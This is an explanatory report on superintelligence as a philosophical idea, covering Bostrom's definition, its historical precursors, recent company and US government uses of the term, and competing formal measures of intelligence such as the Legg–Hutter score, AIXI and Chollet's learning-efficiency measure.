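# Superintelligence as a philosophical idea: what it would mean for a mind to vastly exceed human intelligence

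## What is meant by superintelligence, and where does the idea come from?

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all fields of interest. This definition is adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* made the term known beyond a small circle of specialists. Nobody has yet built or encountered such a mind, but philosophers care about the idea because it bears on old questions, such as whether intelligence is one thing that a mind can have more of, and whether a far better reasoner would also be morally better. The idea also matters in practice because several AI companies now say they intend to build a superintelligence.

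### The definition, part by part

"Greatly exceeds" is the vaguest part of the definition, and Bostrom has worded it several ways. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), posted to an internet mailing list that August, uses "greatly outperforms", and *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) uses "vastly outperforms". None of these wordings gives a number or a unit for measuring the gap, but all of them require a wide one. A mind only slightly better than the best living physicist at physics and the best living poet at poetry would not qualify.

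A superintelligence is most naturally compared with the best human in each field, such as the world champion in chess and the best living diplomat in diplomacy. No single person comes close to that standard. The 2014 wording drops "the best" and refers only to humans. Taken literally, it might include a mind that far exceeds the average person but only equals the specialists. Hardly anyone uses "superintelligence" that way, so the older wording is the safer guide.

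The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" sets how broad a superintelligence's abilities must be. "Virtually" allows a few gaps, so a mind that cannot taste might judge wine poorly and still qualify. "Of interest" excludes trivial skills. The range is still wide, because Bostrom counts more as intelligence than an exam can test. The 1998 definition includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and in 2009 Bostrom explained "intelligence" as a range of cognitive capacities that includes creativity and social intuition as well as book-learning. On this account, a machine that proved every theorem it was given but could not tell when a listener was upset would not be a superintelligence.

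The breadth requirement also excludes large organisations, which people often propose as examples of superintelligence. A company can design an airliner, which no individual can do. But Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies and the scientific community don't count, because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This example supports only the claim about breadth. Bostrom gave no argument that an organisation is not an intellect, and his 2014 book softened that position by allowing for a collective form of superintelligence.

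Bostrom deliberately left open how the mind is built. The 1998 paper mentions a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue, and the *FAQ* adds a human brain with extra circuitry. A superintelligence therefore need not be artificial, and a sufficiently clever alien would count. Most writers discuss machines because machines have advantages over brains. Bostrom noted, for example, that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and that a copy of a machine mind can start with everything its predecessors learned, whereas a child has to learn everything anew.

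Bostrom's definition also leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, meaning whether it would have any experience of its own. He defined superintelligence by performance, which can be observed from outside. A machine can beat a person at chess, for example, whether or not it experiences anything.

Another gap in the definition is that it covers what a mind can do but not what it wants. Discussing wants requires three more terms. An *agent* is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a fox or, arguably, a robot vacuum cleaner. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants only because it helps to reach another goal. If someone saves money to buy a boat, wants the boat in order to sail, and wants to sail for its own sake, then the money and the boat are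 instrumental goals and sailing is the final goal. A goal can also be both, as health is for people who value it in itself and need it for their work.

Bostrom's definition does not require a superintelligence to be an agent. One can at least describe a system that answers any question better than any expert but has no goals. But a superintelligence must excel at planning and strategy, among other fields, so it would have to be able to work out how to reach almost any goal, even if it had none.

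### AGI and narrow superhuman systems

People often use "superintelligence" loosely for two other things. The first is a *narrow superhuman system*, which is far better than people in only one or a few fields. For example, the chess program Stockfish beats the world champion while running on an ordinary laptop, but it can only play chess. Bostrom makes the same point in his 2014 book with another chess program, Deep Fritz.

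*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. An AGI working in an office could do ordinary office tasks, such as learning the filing system, drafting a contract, noticing that a client is losing patience, and finding a cheaper supplier, about as well as a competent employee. A superintelligence in the same office would draft the contract better than the best lawyers and handle the client better than the best negotiators, and it could also take on a problem that had defeated the best mathematicians.

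Bostrom's definition requires abilities that are both broad and far above human level. Stockfish doesn't meet it because it only plays chess, and neither does the office worker, who can do many kinds of tasks but not far better than other people. Real systems may not clearly fit any of these labels, since a program can be far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

### Superior minds before the computer

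The idea that human intellect is not the highest possible is much older than computing. Thomas Aquinas worked out a detailed version in the thirteenth century, in the *Summa Theologiae*. He argued that humans gather their ideas through the senses and then reason step by step from premises to conclusions. Angels, which have no bodies, see the conclusion in the premise at once, and higher angels understand more with fewer ideas. Aquinas thus ranked minds with humans at the bottom, and held that the minds above ours understand in a different way as well as knowing more facts. He also held that angels cannot, by their natural powers, know the secret thoughts of a human heart or the free choices that people have yet to make.

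In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a very different superior mind, which later writers named Laplace's demon. It knows every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and it can calculate everything else from these. Nothing is uncertain to it, and the future is as plain as the past. Unlike Aquinas's angels, which understand in a way that humans cannot, the demon does what astronomers already do when they predict an eclipse, only without limit. Laplace described human astronomy as a feeble sketch of this intelligence. He gave the demon no goals, and it never acts.

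In 1863, Samuel Butler added two lasting ideas: that people might create a superior mind, and that it might become their rival. They appeared in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter he wrote under a pseudonym to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and argued that people were breeding their own successors. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The letter ends by urging the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to say how far Butler was joking.

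Butler didn't explain how a machine could think, but by 1951 Alan Turing, who had helped to found computer science, had proposed a digital computer that would learn from experience, somewhat as a child does. In a talk that year, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing said he expected that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and referred to *Erewhon*, the novel into which Butler had worked the 1863 letter.

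The first careful definition came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is close to Bostrom's later definition, but it requires superiority in "all" activities rather than "virtually all", and it covers only machines. Good added that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later literature is about this condition, which Good mentioned only briefly.

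In "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described several routes to it, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain. He argued that people cannot forecast what happens after it arrives, because the minds that shape events will be ones that forecasters cannot model. This argument is in slight tension with the confidence of his forecast but doesn't contradict it, since someone could predict when superhuman intelligence will arrive without being able to predict what will follow.

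In a 1998 paper, Bostrom estimated when computer hardware would match the human brain. He assumed that a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 connections, and that each connection carries about 100 signals a second at 5 bits a signal. This gave roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a figure of 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the workings of the retina. Given how fast computers were improving, Bostrom concluded that hardware to match a brain would probably exist before the end of the first quarter of the twenty-first century, and might arrive as early as 2004. The estimate was rough, since the two figures differ by a factor of a thousand. Bostrom also acknowledged that computing power alone does not produce a mind, and went on to discuss software. The definition of superintelligence at the start of the paper mattered more to the history of the idea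 than these calculations. It is general enough to cover a machine, an altered human or an angel, and one can accept it without accepting any forecast.

The 2014 book's largest addition to earlier work was its discussion of goals. Bostrom argued that a mind's intelligence does very little to determine its final goals, a claim philosophers still dispute. The book also reached an audience that its predecessors had not. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described it as "a dense meditation on artificial intelligence" that had nonetheless become a *Times* best-seller.

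### From philosophy to company names and executive orders

Within about ten years, companies had made superintelligence a business goal. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and helped to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 under Alexandr Wang. In October of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is Bostrom's idea in slightly different words. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban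 in the US Congress, according to the Roll Call headline *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The word is used more widely now but is still imprecise. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Wang warning of superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The figure presupposes a scale on which one mind can score a thousand times as much as another, but no such scale is generally accepted.

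The US government made a sharper break on September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the terminology. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Trump has since explained the preference: "It's not artificial, it's super." But "artificial" describes where a mind comes from, while "super" describes how good it is.

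The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order applies the new term to whatever federal law already classed as artificial intelligence and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. Dickey (2026) notes in *AI by any other name?* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a statutory definition of the new term.

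Usage is mixed. Giella found a State Department page that introduces an initiative on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a model that is near or has reached "the high bar of super intelligence", which is close to how philosophers use the term. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, on the military news site Defense One, had already pointed out that Trump was taking over "an existing term of art".

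The government's definition and Bostrom's each cover things the other excludes. The statute behind the order covers any machine-based system that, for objectives people have defined, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Spam filters and Stockfish both fit that description. An enhanced human brain does not, because it isn't a machine-based system, but a capable enough one would meet Bostrom's definition. More awkwardly, the statute might also exclude a machine that pursued objectives no human had defined, which is the case that has worried people since Butler.

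A term that covers spam filters but may exclude machines with their own goals is little help in asking what a mind far beyond ours would be like or what it would want. The rest of this report therefore uses "superintelligence", as one word in lower case, in Bostrom's sense.

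## What is intelligence, and can one definition cover humans and machines?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares minds by how well they perform and leaves open what intelligence is. Researchers disagree about that. Psychologists often mean a general factor called g, which they estimate from test scores. AI researchers have proposed definitions that also cover machines. Of the two best known, one defines intelligence as success at reaching goals and the other as efficiency at learning new skills. The goal-based definition comes closest to covering every possible mind, but scoring minds with it requires deciding how much each task counts, and different weights can reverse the ranking of two minds.

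### The g factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for instance, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic. Early in the twentieth century, the English psychologist Charles Spearman attributed these correlations to a general ability that contributes to all mental tasks, and called it g, for "general intelligence".

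To extract g, a psychologist gives many people many tests, calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, and looks for one hidden quantity that would explain all the correlations. In the simplest version, each test has a "loading" between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly it correlates with the hidden quantity, and the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and shape puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic and shape puzzles at 0.56. The only positive loadings that fit are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for the puzzles. With more tests, usually no set of loadings fits exactly, so the psychologist uses the one that fits best. The psychologist then estimates each person's g from all their scores, giving the most weight to tests with high loadings.

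The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter accept in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that such tests measure something real in people. The scores are stable over time and predict academic performance well. But g is a statistic about differences among people. If everyone had the same abilities, test scores would not vary or correlate, and there would be no g to extract, however clever everyone was. A thousand copies of one chess program have no g for the same reason. A researcher could run the analysis on a varied collection of programs, but the result would describe that collection and might change with next year's programs.

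IQ scores have a similar limitation, because they place a person relative to a population. American tests commonly set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. On a normal curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200 or higher, and 76 billion is far more people than are alive. The scale stops being meaningful well before it reaches a mind vastly better than any human.

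Human intelligence tests also assume that the test-taker is human. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could get a respectable IQ score using a few separate algorithms for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, yet be nearly useless at anything else. This isn't a concern with people because they don't have a separate mental module for IQ questions.

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the tests contain only tasks that people can do, so even a very high g is weak evidence of ability at tasks in general. He compares g with physical fitness. Scores for sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would probably correlate, and an analyst could extract a "physical g" from them, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks human thought is specialised in the same way. For example, people are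 very good at finding short routes between points on a flat map but bad at finding the longest one, and they can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to a person, a fly or any possible machine. They compared psychologists' definitions and found a shared idea of an individual succeeding at some goal in surroundings it doesn't fully know. They summed this up as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it mathematically.

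In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Rewards let a tester set a goal without using language, as a trainer does by giving a dog treats. The agent takes the goal as given, so the score covers only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to achieve whatever goals an agent has.

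The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, including its rules for giving rewards. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
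- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
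- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's total score.

The results of this formula depend mostly on the weights. Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Equal weighting also runs into the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. A measure that treated all problems alike would therefore give a genius the same score as someone guessing at random. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by giving simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the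 position in the sequence, fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that tries actions and records in a table which ones worked would score higher, since it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank, but they thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses.

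The score also doesn't depend on how an agent gets its results. A huge table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

### Why the choice of reference machine matters

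The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A sorting program is short in a language with a built-in sort command but may need a page of code in another. In the formula, a "reference machine" serves as the language, so K(μ) depends on which machine is chosen.

A toy case shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose there are only three tasks and two agents, A and B, and that two reference machines assign these complexities:

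| Task | A's reward | B's reward | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit, weight 0.5 | 1 bit, weight 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 bits, weight 0.25 | 3 bits, weight 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 bits, weight 0.125 | 4 bits, weight 0.0625 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and B scores 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5875, so B is more intelligent. On the second machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875, and B scores 0.25 + 0.1125 + 0.05625 = 0.41875, so A is more intelligent. The ranking reverses, though neither agent has changed, because describing each of the two tasks at which B excels takes one more bit on the second machine.

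Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change the ranking, and they offer a partial reply. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of that program. They expect the effect to be minor when the machines are simple and the agents are highly intelligent, because such agents do well on almost every task. An agent that beat its rival on all three tasks in the table would stay ahead on every machine.

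The reply is weaker for agents with different strengths. The number of extra bits is fixed, but each one halves a weight. If the translation program is 100 bits long, a weight can shrink by a factor of about 10³⁰, which is enough to reverse most rankings. Legg and Hutter mention attempts to identify a uniquely simple machine, but say nobody has found an elegant solution.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

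Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, an ideal agent that gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. AIXI exists only as a mathematical definition, and nobody could build it.

AIXI begins with hypotheses. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer could simulate.

It then gives each hypothesis a starting probability based on its simplicity, using the same weights as the score. Suppose a coin is either fair or follows a fixed pattern, and the first hypothesis takes 3 bits to describe while the second takes 5. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI initially assigns the fair coin four times the probability of the pattern.

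After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened. The pattern predicts each toss with certainty, while the fair coin gives each result a probability of one half. After two tosses that match the pattern, the hypotheses are equally likely, and after five the pattern is eight times as likely.

Finally, AIXI plans by considering all the actions it might take and all the ways the world might respond. It weighs these futures by its current probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Looking ahead matters because the best next step may bring no immediate reward. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward at every turn and climbing brings none, but sliding down afterwards brings a much larger one. AIXI would climb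 to get the larger reward, and it also explores whenever it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later.

AIXI has the best average score, but it doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. In the thirteenth round, he shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player would have learned to say yes by then and would die, while a very dim player might say no and live.

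No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result would require running every shorter program to see what it prints. Some of them never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the score "only asymptotically computable". A program can get ever closer to the true value, but there is no general way to calculate how close it is. Even if the complexities were known, AIXI's planning would take an impossible amount of computing.

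AIXI also cannot model itself as part of the world in which it acts, because its hypotheses cover only computable worlds and AIXI is not computable. For the same reason, it would have no correct hypothesis about its opponent in a game against another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other agents of their own kind. The paper also notes that a badly chosen starting weighting of hypotheses can keep the original AIXI from ever learning to act well.

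Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had shown how much harm a bad choice of reference machine can do. Suppose the machine has a very short program for a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed routine, such as sitting still, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They call that outcome "hell". An AIXI with this machine keeps sitting still unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never moves, it never gets evidence that hell is imaginary. Pure prediction is much safer, because a forecaster discovers its errors whatever it does, and changing the machine adds only a limited number of them.

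When AIXI uses one reference machine and the examiner uses another, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable routine, however stupid, can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Hutter helped to define, is "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and one proposal for excluding them is to allow only machines that a reference machine can imitate with a short program. But as Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), observes, someone then has to choose the reference machine. Unless someone can justify one choice of machine, the formula gives no absolute scale of intelligence. Some comparisons still hold whatever the machine, because an agent that does better in every environment always gets the higher score.

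### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that are useful for many other things. A program may play equally well because its developers built in the right knowledge or gave it a huge number of practice games. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet argues that developers can raise a program's skill as far as they like with built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

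He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out some technical detail, a task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. "Priors" measures how much of the solution the system had at the start, and "experience" measures how much relevant new information it received while learning. Both are fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution. The full measure averages over a chosen set of tasks, each multiplied by the value that the examiner places on it.

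"Generalisation difficulty" is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the new situations in a task differ from the practice ones. It is high when the simplest rule that fits the practice examples needs a lot of changing to work in the test. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but a new point, −0.1, is also true. A learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

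Suppose two learners reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.8 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent on this task, although both end up equally skilled.

A machine that came into existence already better than every human expert in every field would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but it would score close to zero on Chollet's because it would have had almost nothing to learn. The Legg–Hutter score falls between the two. An agent that learns slowly scores lower because it misses rewards along the way, but what it knew at the start doesn't count against it. Built-in knowledge surely has to count in judging what a superintelligence could do. Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting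 how a system will cope with something its makers did not foresee.

Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible minds. He argues that intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and that people have no good way to assess tasks that mean nothing to them, so a human frame of reference is "necessary". Under his definition, a machine could still be more intelligent than people if it learned human tasks more efficiently or learned a wider range of tasks. But the examiner has to decide which tasks matter, much as the user of the Legg–Hutter score has to choose a reference machine. Chollet makes this choice openly, while users of the Legg–Hutter score can easily overlook it.

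He doesn't present his formula as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

### Google DeepMind's defence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, offers a new defence of the goal-based approach. Legg and Hutter, who both now work at DeepMind, are among its fourteen authors. The paper uses the score, though not literally, to argue that intelligence forms a continuum with AIXI at its upper end. It holds that AGI and superintelligence need no exact thresholds on this continuum, as long as there is a large gap between them.

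They reply to critics who find "all computable tasks" too broad that one could restrict the score to tasks of human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees. A less disruptive method is to choose a reference machine that gives more weight to the environments that matter, though they accept that this choice may have practical consequences. They also note that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a small set of tests, but that AIXI must eventually win as the set grows broader, provided it has seen the same training data. They add that real systems may still have uneven abilities.

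Nobody can run AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues argue that this doesn't make it useless, because theory often comes well before engineering. Knowing thermodynamics, for example, doesn't immediately enable anyone to build a modern combustion engine. Programs that approximate AIXI already exist and improve with more computing power, though the simplest ones need impractical amounts. Genewein and colleagues also see a link with today's language models, which learn by predicting text. Good prediction requires finding compact regularities, so they regard this training as a rough, feasible version of AIXI's predictor, to which developers can add planning. They acknowledge that these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

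The comparison with thermodynamics is somewhat generous. Engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate, for example, the greatest possible efficiency of an engine running between two temperatures, but nobody can calculate the exact Legg–Hutter score of a person or a language model. A "large gap" in score also has no definite meaning until someone chooses a reference machine. The framework is more convincing as an account of ideal learning and planning than as a way to compare actual minds.

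### Is more computing power more intelligence?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025) approve of Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and good decisions but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they doubt that "simple" has a clear meaning. The formula defines simplicity exactly, but only relative to a reference machine, so this second objection is close to Leike and Hutter's theorem.

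Dominitz and Manski's second objection is that computing power is not intelligence. An abacus or a pocket calculator can do sums faster and more accurately than its owner, but nobody thinks it is more intelligent. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and behavioural economics, used the term "bounded rationality" for the limits on how much people can calculate. Dominitz and Manski note that neither he nor his followers called those limits a lack of intelligence.

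On one account, intelligence lies in working out which possibilities to take seriously before making a decision. One example is a US election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded. If the people who didn't respond were just like those who did, Trump's support was 54.4%. If one assumes nothing about them, it could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. The first estimate is far too precise, and the second is too wide to be much use. An intelligent analyst looks for believable assumptions that narrow the range. Neither a faster computer nor a larger poll with the same low response rate would supply them.

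Dominitz and Manski admit that defining intelligence as the ability to specify a "realistic" set of possibilities only moves the vagueness into the word "realistic". Their abacus comparison works best for machines that carry out a procedure a person has chosen. It fits less well with the recent AI work that Genewein and colleagues list, such as proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, because finding a procedure is much of that task. A proof can be checked, however, which is often impossible for the opinions of people who never answered a poll.

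The calculator example shows that speed alone is not enough for intelligence. It leaves open whether a computer could also do the part that Dominitz and Manski value. They doubt that machines built on current methods will find better assumptions about missing data than people do. But they allow that a different form of intelligence might one day find a clearly best way to decide under uncertainty, one as incomprehensible to people today as quantum mechanics would have been to people in the nineteenth century.

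## What would it mean to be vastly more intelligent, and in what ways?

A mind that does better than another at everything is more intelligent on any sensible account. Most comparisons are harder because each mind is better at some things, so the answer depends on how much weight each ability gets. A claim such as "a thousand times smarter" is even harder to interpret, since it requires a unit of intelligence and nobody has one. But people can measure how fast a mind thinks and count how many copies of it are working. Two of the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book come from increasing those numbers. The third, which he calls quality, has no obvious unit.

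### Is there a single scale?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew an influential picture of intelligence as a single scale in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. The scale starts with a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot" and Einstein almost touching, and it continues far beyond Einstein. Yudkowsky puts the two men so close together because they have nearly the same brain, built from the same parts, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. He wrote that most people instead imagine a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal socially only with other humans.

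The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky called this a cultural gap, since he had been reading about fictional minds the size of planets from age twelve. He conceded that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky's distances are between brain designs, and Hofstadter may have been thinking of achievements. A small change in design can make a large difference to performance, just as one misplaced character can crash a program. Hardly anyone alive in 1915 could have produced general relativity, although their brains had all the same parts as Einstein's. So the short gap in Yudkowsky's diagram doesn't establish that the people on either side of it were close in ability, and the long empty stretch on the right doesn't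 show what minds there could do.

The diagram is more persuasive as a warning against treating human genius as the top of the scale. Yudkowsky points out that evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for disputes over meat, and that people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, despite having trillions of synapses. It would be a strange coincidence if such a brain were also the best possible one for physics.

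The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has a scientific way to do this. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other respects. Kelly thinks intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, each with its own scale, so he considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He expects future machines to be "extra-human", meaning outside human experience but not necessarily above it.

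The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept a goal-based definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, but they see no correct way to divide the world into kinds of task or to decide how much each kind should count. For instance, recognising objects in a cluttered room and reading someone's mood both take a great deal of intelligence, but it is unclear whether either should count as much as solving word puzzles. One way of dividing and weighting tasks might give a system an overall score of 3.56, while another, equally plausible, would give it a very different score. The choice of reference machine creates a similar problem for the Legg–Hutter score, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel make their argument without mathematics.

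### Better at everything

Kevin Kelly's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to him in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* with an example from baseball. A center fielder needs to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit hard. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so they are all better center fielders than he is, however throwing is weighed against running.

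In mathematical terms, mind A dominates mind B if A does at least as well as B on every dimension and better on at least one. A then scores higher under every scoring system that gives each dimension some positive weight. The arbitrary weights that worry Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore affect which mind ranks higher only when neither dominates the other.

Dominance, where one mind is better than another at every ability, becomes rarer as the number of abilities grows. Suppose two minds have n abilities that vary independently, and each mind has an even chance of being better at each one. The chance that one mind dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one half for two abilities and about 1 in 524,000 for 20. Human abilities are correlated, as the g factor reflects, so people dominate one another more often than this. But that correlation does not carry over to comparisons between a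 person and a machine, and a machine would need a very large advantage to dominate.

Bostrom's definition is slightly weaker, since it requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, charts an imaginary superintelligence across 20 domains and places it above humans in all but three. Whether three exceptions are too many depends on what they are and how finely the domains are divided. "Vision" could be one domain or fifty. A reader of Felten's post raised the related worry that people know what skills a center fielder needs but have no comparable list for intelligence. A machine could beat everyone at every skill on a list and still lack one that the list omits.

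Kevin Kelly also argues that no machine will ever be better than people at everything. Engineers always face trade-offs, he says, so a mind that does many things will do none of them as well as a specialist. That is often true when two designs have the same resources. But a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not every specialised machine, and it could have far more computing power than a brain or run a specialist program when it needed one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their brains work differently from machines. A different design makes a different pattern of strengths likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people will be better than machines at anything.

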